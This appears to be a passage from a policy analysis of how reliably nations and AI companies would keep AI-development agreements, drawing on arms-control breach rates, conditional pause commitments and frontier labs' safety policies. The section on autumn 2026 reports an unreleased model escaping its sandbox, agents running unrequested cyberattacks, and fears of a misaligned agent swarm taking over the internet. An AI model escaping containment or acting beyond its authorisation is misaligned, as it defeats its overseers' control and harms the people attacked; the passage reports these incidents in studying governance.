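| Washington Naval Treaty | 5 | 1923–1936 | Japanese and Italian cruisers about 20% over their announced size | The United States missed most of Japan's breaches | Japan withdrew and the limits lapsed |
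| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | About 190 | Since 1970 | Secret nuclear work in Iraq, Iran, Libya and North Korea | About 10 years for Iraq, 17 for Iran | In force; one withdrawal in its first 50 years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 193 | Since 1997 | Syrian chemical attacks after Syria joined in 2013; Russian nerve agent attack in England in 2018 | Days to months for attacks, years for hidden stocks | In force; members had destroyed all declared stocks by 2023 |
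| INF Treaty (medium-range missiles) | 2 | 1988–2019 | Russian cruise missile, tested from 2008 by the American account | About 6 years until a public accusation | The United States withdrew |
| New START (long-range nuclear weapons) | 2 | 2011–2026 | Russia refused inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023 | None, since Russia acted openly | Expired |
| Landmine ban | Over 160 | Since 1999 | Ukrainian forces scattered mines in 2022 | Under a year | In force; five countries left in 2025–26 |
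| Montreal Protocol (ozone layer) | 198 | Since 1989 | Factories in eastern China made the banned gas CFC-11 after 2012 | About 6 years | In force; emissions had fallen again by 2019 |

Most members have kept most of these promises. No country has built nuclear weapons while under the NPT and its inspections, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* Earth.Org's *Lessons for COP30* reports that countries have phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances. Still, every agreement in the table has had at least one serious breach.

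The CFC-11 breach should have been easier to find than a secret AI training run would be, because anyone with the right instruments can measure the gas in the air. The Montreal Protocol required all countries to stop producing CFC-11 by 2010, but scientists noticed that its concentration was falling more slowly than it should have been. In 2018 they reported that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year since 2012. A year later, researchers used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the increase to eastern China. The factories responsible were breaking Chinese law as well as undermining the treaty, and emissions dropped after the authorities cracked down.

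The landmine ban failed through withdrawal rather than cheating. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left because Russia, which had never joined, had invaded Ukraine and they wanted mines for their own borders. The treaty doesn't let a country at war complete a withdrawal, so Ukraine announced that it was suspending its membership instead. An AI agreement that leaves out a dangerous rival could lose its members in the same way, even if none of them cheats.

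An agreement can end without anyone being caught violating it, as New START did. In 2021 the United States and Russia extended the treaty by five years without conditions, according to CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*. Russia later suspended its participation but offered to respect the central limits for another year after the treaty expired. The Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* reports that President Trump declined, preferring to seek a new arrangement that would include China.

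### From a breach rate to a chance of lasting

Suppose that 3% of intact agreements suffer a serious breach each year. The chance of getting through one year is 97%, and the chance of getting through ten is 0.97 multiplied by itself ten times, or 74%. If b is the annual breach rate and n is the number of years,

chance of lasting = (1 − b)^n

| Annual breach rate | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
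| 1% | 98% | 95% | 90% |
| 3% | 94% | 86% | 74% |
| 5% | 90% | 77% | 60% |
| 10% | 81% | 59% | 35% |

The rate here is for the whole agreement. If each of three members had an independent 3% chance of cheating each year, only 40% of agreements would last ten years without a breach. A government deciding whether to trust a single rival needs the rate for that rival alone.

The leading military powers host nearly all frontier AI developers, so it makes sense to start with their record when estimating how often AI agreements would be kept. Seven of their best-known agreements meant to last at least ten years are the Washington Naval Treaty, the 1963 ban on nuclear tests above ground, the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the INF Treaty, START and New START.

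All seven were still in force after ten years, but three had been seriously breached by then. Japan built its oversized cruisers, the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme, and around 1980 it also began building a radar at Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that the ABM Treaty prohibited. The other four, or 57%, had no known serious breach in that time, which corresponds to an annual breach rate of about 5.4%.

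The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a breach. Chayes and Chayes hold that the Soviet violations of arms treaties, including the radar, threatened neither American security nor the basic bargain against missile defences. Not counting the radar as a breach raises the share of agreements kept to five in seven, or 71%, and lowers the annual breach rate to 3.3%. Counting every agreement that formally survived as kept would give 100%.

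Seven cases are too few for a precise estimate. If every success rate seemed equally likely beforehand, four successes in seven imply a 90% chance that the true rate is between 29% and 81%. The cases also aren't fully independent, because the Soviet Union or Russia took part in six of them.

### Breaches that nobody has found

The number of known breaches is a minimum, because some breaches have not yet been discovered. Suppose each agreement has a 3% chance of being breached each year, and outsiders take five years to discover a breach. When the agreements are ten years old, outsiders will know only about breaches that began in the first five years. They will think that 14% of the agreements have been breached, when the true figure is 26%.

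Outsiders may never discover some breaches. If they discover only half, a known breach rate of 3% a year means a true rate of 6%, and the share of agreements that last ten years falls from 74% to 54%. Among the seven great-power agreements, one undiscovered breach would cut the success rate from 57% to 43%.

Accusations can also be wrong or impossible to settle. The Arms Control Association notes that American officials have accused China of secretly testing a nuclear weapon in 2020, which would violate the 1996 test ban. Counting every accusation as a breach will therefore make the estimate of q too low. Waiting for a confession will make it too high, since governments can take years to admit a breach. The Soviet Union admitted only in 1989 that the Krasnoyarsk radar broke the rules, six years after American satellites spotted it.

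### What the statistical studies measure

In a 2022 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and their colleagues examined whether treaties work by combining the statistical studies they could find. Poirier told Nautilus, in *Do International Treaties Work*, that they searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies. Of these, 82 gave enough detail to combine, and the analysis covered 53 treaties. The researchers converted each result to a common scale to compare, for example, effects on trade with effects on child labour.

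In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman report that only trade and finance treaties had consistent measurable benefits. They report no measurable effect for treaties on security, the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises or maritime issues. Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design feature that seemed to help. Provisions for complaints, oversight and transparency were not associated with better results.

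These findings are discouraging for an AI treaty, but they don't show that countries usually cheat. Members can comply perfectly with a treaty that has no effect because they would have behaved the same way without it. The review also left out bilateral agreements, such as New START. Its result on transparency groups governments' reports on their own human rights records with inspections of missile factories, which reveal much more.

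In 2016, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu studied only the NPT. Countries choose whether to join, and those that don't want nuclear weapons have little reason to refuse, so simply comparing members with non-members would make the treaty look more effective than it is. They instead used each country's other characteristics to estimate how likely it was to join in each year, then compared members with non-members that had looked similarly likely to join.

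CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports an estimated 6.65% chance that a country outside the treaty would pursue nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14% for a country inside it. If each year were independent, about half of non-members would pursue them at some point in ten years, compared with 11% of members.

That is fairly strong evidence that the treaty restrained some countries, though only six of 13 statistical studies had linked membership to less proliferation. The other seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Matching also can't account for hidden ambitions, and a government that wants nuclear weapons has good reason to hide it. Simmons, a political scientist, calls the available corrections for such problems "highly imperfect" in her review of research on treaty violations. The 1.14% rate is probably too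 optimistic for AI, because the countries that matter most are already developing the technology and want more of it.

### Whether countries promise only what they would do anyway

Downs and colleagues argue that high compliance rates can be misleading even when accurate. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the local orchestras. She counts very few mistakes at concerts, but the orchestras have switched to easier music, so she can't tell from the count how well they would play a difficult symphony. Governments similarly choose which agreements to attempt, and they seldom spend years negotiating ones they expect members to break.

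Downs and colleagues allow for this by considering the depth of an agreement, meaning how far it makes countries depart from what they would otherwise have done. Many arms treaties were shallow. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreement, in 1972, froze the number of land-based long-range missile launchers when the United States was building none, and let the Soviet Union finish those it had started. The second allowed each side to increase its nuclear weapons by 50% to 70%. Even the Montreal Protocol may have required little. Most of the cuts in CFC emissions came before countries ratified it, and Barrett himself had suggested in 1994 that they might have done nearly as much without it.

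Deeper agreements need stronger penalties, because a country gains more by cheating when the others give up more. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with two countries that each charge a 100% tariff on the other's goods. If they agree to cut tariffs by 5%, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to stop either from cheating. They can sustain a cut of at most about 37%, and only if each threatens to end cooperation forever. World trade rules developed in a similar way. Before 1995, a country accused of breaking them could block retaliation, and the members authorised it only once. When the members agreed to much deeper cuts in trade barriers, they also made retaliation almost automatic.

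Downs and colleagues were criticising a view that Chayes and Chayes had helped to develop. Their *On Compliance*, published three years earlier, contains a partial answer. Chayes and Chayes argue that countries work out what they want partly by negotiating. Officials from many departments argue over the terms, and by the end a country may decide that restraint is in its interest when it hadn't thought so before. A promise also changes how others will react. If there had been no ABM Treaty and the Soviet Union had built a missile defence system, the United States would have responded with a military or political step of its own. Building one in breach of the treaty would have endangered cooperation on everything else.

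Shallow agreements can also deepen. A 1985 convention on the ozone layer contained no limits. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol required countries to halve their use of CFCs, and in 1990 they agreed to stop using them completely.

Chayes and Chayes think few breaches are deliberate. They attribute many more to vague wording, a lack of money or expertise, and the time it takes to change an economy. Four years after the Montreal Protocol, only about half its members had fully reported their CFC use, mostly because poorer countries lacked the means to do so. Chayes and Chayes also doubt that anyone can measure overall compliance. They ask how to score Iraq, which invaded Iran and Kuwait but never crossed its borders with Turkey, Jordan or Saudi Arabia.

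Past compliance can help predict what a rival will do, whatever the reasons for it, provided that the new agreement resembles the old ones. A pause on advanced AI would be deeper than nearly all of them, since each side would give up something it believes could decide its economic and military future. The objection from Downs and colleagues is therefore a good reason to expect a higher breach rate for a pause. A licensing rule that mostly required tests careful developers already run would be much shallower, so the historical rate would suit it better.

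### The agreements that nobody signed

Some possible agreements are missing from the record because the parties never found an acceptable way to check compliance, so no agreement was made. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) models a country that might secretly build weapons and a rival that wants to make sure it doesn't. Monitoring has to reveal enough that cheating isn't worth the risk, but not so much that the rival would do better to use the information in an attack or an arms race.

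For example, suppose a country would cheat unless it had at least a 60% chance of being caught, and foreign spies alone would catch it 30% of the time. Inspections could make up the difference. But if inspections thorough enough to raise the chance above 50% also exposed the country's weaknesses, no level of inspection would satisfy both sides, and they wouldn't sign even if both wanted to stop.

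Coe and Vaynman test this idea against documents from three periods. The arms races in those periods account for almost 40% of the world's military build-up in the past two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which take years to build and are hard to hide from spies. They never agreed to limit aircraft, because a factory that made airliners could quickly switch to bombers. Britain also refused inspections that would have revealed how few military supplies it had.

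The INF Treaty became possible when negotiators found less intrusive ways to inspect. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised it couldn't accept them itself. The final treaty included a sensor at a missile factory that detected whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

AI looks more like aircraft than battleships because the same chips can train a forbidden system or run an ordinary business. Large data centres are easier to find than the programs running inside them. If the two sides can't agree on how to check those programs, they may not reach an agreement at all, so a government should lower its estimate of the chance that its rival signs.

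Governments can trust a cheater, but they can also mistake secrecy for cheating, as the United States did with Iraq. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, but it still obstructed inspections because Saddam Hussein feared that they would help the United States overthrow him. He had reason to fear this, since the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. An AI agreement could collapse because one side makes the same mistake.

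### A range for an AI agreement

For a five-year pause by the United States and China, the great-power record suggests an annual breach rate of about 5%. Any adjustment to this is a judgement. With good inspections, doubling the rate to 10% is a reasonable allowance for the pause's greater depth and for undiscovered breaches. Without inspections, 20% seems more realistic. Of the seven great-power agreements, only the Biological Weapons Convention had neither inspections nor a reliable way to check from outside, and the Soviet Union broke it from the start.

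The table applies each rate to the worked example, in which the break-even probability was 2% with certain compliance and 30% with none.

| Agreement | Annual breach rate | q over five years | p* if D is 2 | p* if D is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As reliable as past great-power agreements | 5% | 77% | 3.6% | 14% |
| Deep pause with good inspections | 10% | 59% | 5.4% | 27% |
| Deep pause without inspections | 20% | 33% | 10% | 62% |

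For a rival that has signed, q is therefore probably between one-third and three-quarters, and about 0.6 is a reasonable starting estimate if inspectors have good access. A government that will restrict itself only if its rival signs can use these figures directly. A government that is already restricting itself must multiply them by the chance that the rival will sign, so an even chance would reduce 0.6 to 0.3.

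In these figures, an agreement that fails in its fifth year counts the same as one that never existed. If each year of restraint is equally valuable and both sides learn of a breach at once, a better measure is the average share of the five years that the agreement lasts. At a 10% annual breach rate, that share is 78%, compared with a 59% chance of lasting all five years. The lower figure is safer to use if a rival could gain a lasting lead from a few months of secret work.

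Shorter agreements are easier to keep. At the same 10% annual failure rate, a two-year pause has an 81% chance of lasting. Penalties that take effect without a new political decision should raise q, as should limits on things that outsiders can count. Fear of the technology in both governments also helps.

Technical progress will probably lower q over time. As chips and training methods improve, a developer can reach a forbidden level of capability with less equipment, which is easier to hide. If the annual breach rate began at 5% and rose by five percentage points each year, the agreement's chance of lasting five years would be 44%, compared with 77% if the rate stayed at 5%.

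Compliance also depends heavily on what happens after the first violation. Kaplow (2014) proposes that members look at an agreement's track record when they decide whether to comply, so one breach can encourage others. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, complains that the United States is usually reluctant to confront violators and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The Krasnoyarsk radar case partly supports that complaint, because the United States never seriously considered leaving the ABM Treaty over it. But American officials did make further arms agreements depend on resolving the dispute, and the Soviet Union eventually agreed to tear the radar down. The officials could wait several years because one radar didn't threaten the balance of power, but a secret AI project might not allow them that much time.

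## Making a restriction depend on what others do

When one country has stopped first, its main rivals have rarely followed, and q may be only about 0.1 for a rival that has promised nothing. A developer or government that restricts itself on those odds will probably be restrained while others carry on. It can limit that risk with a conditional commitment, which is a promise to restrict itself that takes effect, continues or lapses depending on what rivals do.

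### Matching, trying and waiting for a quorum

The simplest version is a matching promise, under which the adopter restricts AI only if its rivals do. If they don't, the adopter bears no cost and removes no risk. The expected cost is then qK and the loss avoided is q × L × r, so q cancels and p* is K ÷ (L × r), the same 2% as for a joint restriction. The competitive loss D also drops out, so the promise is no riskier for a government that fears falling behind.

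A trial pause works the other way round. The adopter stops first and resumes if nobody follows, as Irving proposes for companies. Suppose it gives up after a tenth of the planned time. It then bears a tenth of the cost of a failed lone pause and gets a tenth of the benefit:

p* = [qK + 0.1(1 − q)(K + D)] ÷ {L × r × [q + 0.1(1 − q) × s × (1 − λ)]}

This assumes rivals are exactly as careful as the adopter, so m is 1 and drops out. With the values from the worked example and q at 0.1, the expected cost is 0.1 + 0.27, or 0.37. The loss avoided is 50 × 0.118, or 5.9. The threshold is therefore 0.37 / 5.9, or 6.3%, compared with 20% for a pause that runs its full length whatever happens.

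The last column below gives the expected gain, in hundredths of the catastrophe loss, for someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%.

| Commitment, with q at 0.1 | Expected cost | Loss avoided | p* | Net gain at a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause for the full term regardless | 2.8 | 14 | 20% | −1.4 |
| Trial pause | 0.37 | 5.9 | 6.3% | +0.22 |
| Matching promise | 0.1 | 5 | 2% | +0.4 |

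Matching looks best only because the table gives every commitment the same q. Rivals have more reason to follow a competitor that has already stopped than one that promises to stop if they do. If the promise alone would get them to stop less than 5.5% of the time, the trial pause is worth more, even though its threshold is three times as high.

Treaties usually take effect only once enough countries have joined. The Kyoto Protocol needed 55 countries, including industrial countries that had produced 55% of that group's carbon dioxide in 1990. After the United States refused to ratify, the protocol couldn't meet the emissions requirement without Russia, and it took effect only in 2005, seven years after the negotiations ended. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests requires ratification by 44 named countries and has still not taken effect. A high threshold protects the countries that join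 early, but it also lets any country whose ratification is needed block the treaty.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose the competitive loss and the leakage are both proportional to the share of activity outside the restriction. The probabilities of meeting each requirement are invented.

| Share of activity that must join | p* once in force | Net gain at a 10% chance, if in force | Chance of reaching it | Expected net gain |
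|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 7.6% | 0.6 | 50% | 0.3 |
| 90% | 3.2% | 2.8 | 30% | 0.8 |
| 100% | 2% | 4.0 | 10% | 0.4 |

With these figures, an agreement that requires everyone to take part is worth half as much as one that lets a tenth of the activity stay outside. Leaving out that tenth would be a mistake, though, if it belonged to a developer reckless enough to determine the overall risk alone.

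### Whether lost ground comes back

The 6.3% threshold depends on the assumption that competitive loss grows in proportion to time paused, so that pausing for a tenth of the full term causes a tenth of D, and the loss stops growing when the adopter resumes. Customers and investors may not behave like that. If half of D were incurred as soon as the pause began and never recovered, the threshold would be 18.5%. If all of D were, the threshold would be 34%, higher than for a full-term pause, because the adopter would suffer all the damage for a tenth of the benefit. The trial has a lower threshold than the full-term pause only if a failed attempt causes a loss of less than about 55% of D. If the adopter recovered all its lost ground, the threshold would fall to 3.2%.

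A developer's lead is a rough guide to which of these applies. A developer that is a month ahead could try pausing for three weeks and still be ahead when it resumed, if its competitors didn't speed up. A developer with no lead would fall behind during the same pause.

A trial can also be too short for rivals to hold board meetings, check that the pause is real and wind down their own training runs. Suppose a trial lasting a tenth of the planned time has a 3% chance of bringing rivals in, while one lasting a quarter has a 10% chance. The longer trial is then justified at a lower probability of catastrophe, 10.7% rather than 13%. A rival that knows when the pause will end can also wait it out, so an adopter might do better to announce what would make it continue than an end date.

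### How Anthropic's pause commitment changed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-documented case of a company moving from one kind of commitment to another. The first version, from September 2023, set out levels of AI capability and the protections each would require. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the protections in place before reaching the next level. Their assessment, written for the research organisation GovAI, gives their own views.

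A footnote to that promise allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that it was likely to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, widened the exception to let Anthropic lower its protections if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent measures. Anthropic said it would then press the US government to regulate.

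Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect in February 2026, drops the company's commitment to pause. Its stated reason is that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace and the responsible one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this hasn't happened yet. Another reason, Williams and Freund report, is that Anthropic had an incentive not to admit reaching a higher threshold, because reaching one would have triggered very expensive measures or a pause.

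The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, publish a risk report every three to six months and maintain a list of public safety goals, which it does not consider hard commitments. It has moved protection against theft by the most capable governments to its recommendations for the industry.

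An appendix covers competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from July, has three scenarios:

| What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
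| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their protections, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a clearly better safety measure that would cost Anthropic no more to adopt | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The commitment to delay while in the lead is a written version of the late pause in Plan C. The commitment about careful competitors is a matching promise whose entry requirement is that every close competitor must qualify. If Anthropic had three close competitors and each had an independent 70% chance of qualifying, there would be a 34% chance that all three qualified.

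None of the scenarios in the appendix covers the situation that seems most likely, in which several companies are close together and one of them is careless. In April, Anthropic added a statement to the policy that it would strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix leaves out, but this does not commit it to pausing.

The standard for "highly capable" is also demanding. Models must be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the pace of AI progress must double, plausibly because of automated research. In July the company clarified that the standard would not be met if AI tools were making research dramatically faster but overall progress was steady or slowing for other reasons. Two months later its chief executive wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its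 successors. Anthropic decides whether that acceleration amounts to a doubling.

### How outsiders judged the change

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but changed their minds. They already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they would rather it admit this openly than make a promise it would break or escape through a footnote. They also value the risk reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally.

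Williams and Freund's objections are still substantial. Breaking a public promise to pause would have brought scrutiny and possibly regulation, while a report that admits to unacceptable risk and defends going ahead will draw much less attention. A real pause would have been a credible sign of danger and might have led others to act. In the terms used here, Anthropic lowered its own expected cost and may have lowered q. Williams and Freund also worry that the companies that modelled their policies on Anthropic's will copy the retreat without adopting the reporting.

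Some critics felt misled because Anthropic had let people believe its original commitment was binding. Williams and Freund understand the complaint but think the collective action problem is real. They add that a company that cites this problem should campaign harder for regulation, and that it still largely sets its own goals and grades its own progress.

### Competitor clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

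The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework resembles Anthropic's old policy more than its new one. It sets a required level of protection, which OpenAI may lower if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that lowering its protection wouldn't meaningfully add to the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also remain more protective than that developer.

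The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets a much looser condition. The company said that some protections do society little good unless everyone adopts them, and that its own adoption might depend on whether others in the field adopted them too. It did not say how it would decide whether enough of them had.

According to Williams and Freund, the most important difference between Anthropic's old and new policies is where each one starts. The old policy began with strong protections and allowed Anthropic to weaken them if competitors were careless. The new one begins with weaker protections and strengthens them if competitors are careful or Anthropic has a clear lead. The two policies would be much more alike if companies had perfect information, but companies rarely know what their competitors are doing.

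Suppose rivals restrain themselves half the time, and a company gets clear evidence of their behavior in only 40% of cases. A company that restricts itself unless it has clear evidence that rivals are careless will do so 80% of the time. One that waits for clear evidence that rivals are careful will do so 20% of the time. If no further evidence emerges, the worked example's values justify the first policy when the probability of catastrophe is above 5%, and the second when it is above 2%. But the first policy's benefit rises faster with that probability, making it the better choice for anyone who puts the probability above about 6.7%. A company this poorly informed that believes the probability is 10% or more should therefore restrict itself unless it has clear evidence that rivals are careless.

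### The proposals of autumn 2026

The proposals that followed were more ambitious, but most of their restrictions still depended on what others did. OpenAI had just paused without waiting for other companies, because its own system had misbehaved. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that the company had paused its frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI has since described a pause in September, after an escape by an AI agent, and it isn't clear whether there was one pause or two. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted rival labs to join the next time. He told staff about the possibility of coordinating a voluntary pause with them, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

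Days later, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which the other leading companies endorsed. The essay gives two reasons for slowing down now: AI's growing role in building its successors, and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. Amodei fears that within six to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

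Amodei proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators access, and it plans to draw them from several organisations, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The evaluators would make a later promise to slow down easier to believe, though they don't slow development themselves.

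Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reports that Amodei supports a pause in frontier development only as part of a verifiable global freeze that includes China, and warns against delays by the United States alone. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks what China would lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would turn into military domination. He also questions the assumption that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances.

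This disagreement is about D, which can rule out a lone pause but makes no difference to a matching promise. Amodei therefore needs his argument about China to rule out a lone pause, but he can support a joint one without it.

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI should slow down if they want to and stop asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He would rely on product liability rather than government approval to discipline them. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he calls fears about AI a developing "panic".

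Sacks has a point, since no law forces a company to train its next model, and OpenAI's pause showed that stopping is possible. A company that is ahead may also gain from rules that hold everyone in place. Karpf (2026) wants much more regulation than Sacks does, but makes a related complaint in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the man proposing the rules runs the company that is winning.

But being free to slow down doesn't make it worthwhile. In the example of the company with four equal competitors, a joint pause was justified if the chance of catastrophe was at least 2%, while pausing alone required at least 40%. Liability would make the company count more of the harm it might do to others. If that doubled L, the thresholds would fall to 1% and 20%, but the threshold for pausing alone would still be 20 times as high. Liability also can't make a company pay more than it has, which would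 be far too little to cover the harm from a catastrophe.

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that labs agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, but a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. They do say that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment. Without a stated limit or someone to check, nobody outside OpenAI could tell when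 that commitment required it to stop.

The proposed measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely next words. Researchers often use the logarithm of this number, called the loss, which is about 2.3 for a perplexity of ten. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published the company's figures a week earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes him as accepting that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood.

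Within two weeks, Anthropic's chief science officer responded with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. But he thinks a limit based on loss has drawbacks that a complete system of pacing would need to offset. Labs measure loss after the first stage of training, before they use reinforcement learning to teach a model to write code or solve scientific problems. A lab that stopped at a limit on loss could therefore keep improving its models through reinforcement learning, which would be leakage within a single company. If the lab made up half of the lost progress this way, λ would be 50% before counting any response from competitors.

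| Proposal | What its author does alone | What depends on others |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, July | Keeps existing protections and reports on risk | Stronger protections, unless it has a clear lead |
| Amodei, September | Admits outside evaluators | Any limit on the pace of progress |
| OpenAI, November | Publishes its perplexity and rejects superintelligence beyond human control | Shared limits |
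| Kaplan, December | Publishes Anthropic's loss curve | Agreement on what to measure |

When acting alone, the companies mostly share information and keep protections they already have, which burdens them, but much less than a pause would. The exchange of figures is still a small success for going first, since OpenAI revealed figures its rivals wanted to know and one of them soon revealed its own. It worked because each side could see exactly what the other had done.

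### When everyone is waiting

Two companies that each promise to stop if the other does can keep their promises by both stopping or by both racing indefinitely. In the assurance game, each company already prefers to stop once the other has, so a matching promise only states that preference. The promise can reassure a rival that doubted the preference, but it doesn't establish who stops first.

If an agreement takes effect only once enough parties have signed, no one has to restrict itself first. Suppose four companies are offered a contract that requires them all to pause on 1 April, but only if all four have signed by 1 March. Signing carries almost no risk, because each company is bound only if the others are. A company that refuses can no longer claim that it is waiting for its rivals, which may help politicians and customers who want to know why there has been no pause.

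Vague conditions create a separate problem. Anthropic's appendix depends on "strong evidence" about competitors and on whether its own lead is "significant", and the company admits that it will often lack the information and have to use its judgement. It will have an incentive to find the evidence insufficient, because it can keep training for as long as it does. A competitor with a similar policy will be just as uncertain about Anthropic and will have the same incentive.

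Honest mistakes alone could prevent a pause. If four companies each have to recognise that the other three have stopped, they must make 12 correct judgements. Even if each judgement is 95% reliable and independent of the others, all 12 will be right only 54% of the time. At 80% reliability, this falls to 7%. One referee for all four companies would need to make only four correct judgements, which would raise the chances to 81% and 41% respectively. This is a good reason to place the same outside evaluators in every lab and give them the power to declare that a condition has been met.

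A company could remove much of the remaining doubt by writing down which competitors count, what they must stop, who decides whether they have stopped, and what happens if that can't be determined. It may not be able to do all of this by private contract, because competitors that agree to hold back their products may break competition law. Amodei acknowledges that some of the most useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support.

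## Raising the odds that rivals comply

Conditional commitments limit what an adopter loses if rivals don't comply. A government can also try to raise q, the chance that they do comply. It could detect breaches sooner, so a cheater gains less before others respond. It could make breaches less profitable, for example by threatening to cut off trade. Or it could make staying in the agreement more attractive, perhaps by sharing the benefits of safe AI.

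### When cheating pays

In *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, a proposed way of policing AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) model two powers that already have an agreement. Each can keep to it or secretly break it. Once one catches the other breaking it, both abandon the agreement and race.

Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side, and winning the race safely is worth U. Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. If a race ends in catastrophe with probability c, and otherwise the cheater wins with probability w, cheating doesn't pay as long as

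U × (1 − c) × w < 1

Aarne and Petrie set U at 1.5, a compromise between the values for states that want all they can get and states that mostly want to keep what they have. They set c at 10%. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, and an uncontrolled race should be more dangerous than AI development in general. With these values, cheating is worthwhile only if the cheater's chance of winning, w, is above 1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.9), or about 74%.

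Early detection lowers w, the cheater's chance of winning. A cheater that is level with its rival and is caught immediately has about a 50% chance. Suppose each month of undetected work adds five percentage points. Cheating then becomes worthwhile if the project stays secret for about five months or more. If inspectors would find it after three months, w is 65% and cheating is worth 0.88. If they would need eight months, w is 90% and cheating is worth 1.2.

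Penalties for cheating and rewards for complying both raise the chance of winning that a rival needs before cheating is worthwhile. A penalty worth 0.1 raises it from 74% to 81%, which gives inspectors another month and a half. A reward of 0.1 for staying in the agreement has the same effect, but it has to be provided for as long as the agreement lasts, while a penalty that deters cheating never has to be imposed. A rival will also give less weight to a penalty if it doubts anyone would impose it.

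The results depend heavily on how much states want to win. If U is 2, the cheater needs only a 56% chance of winning, and about a month of secrecy is enough. Raising c to 33% brings the required chance back up to 75%. If c is high enough, even a state certain to win should not cheat. Aarne and Petrie put that level at 1/U, or 67% in their example, but their inequality gives 1 − 1/U, or 33%.

They also acknowledge that a state would probably rather lose to people than be destroyed by AI. If losing the race is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the chance the cheater needs falls from 74% to 68%.

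### What inspectors could check

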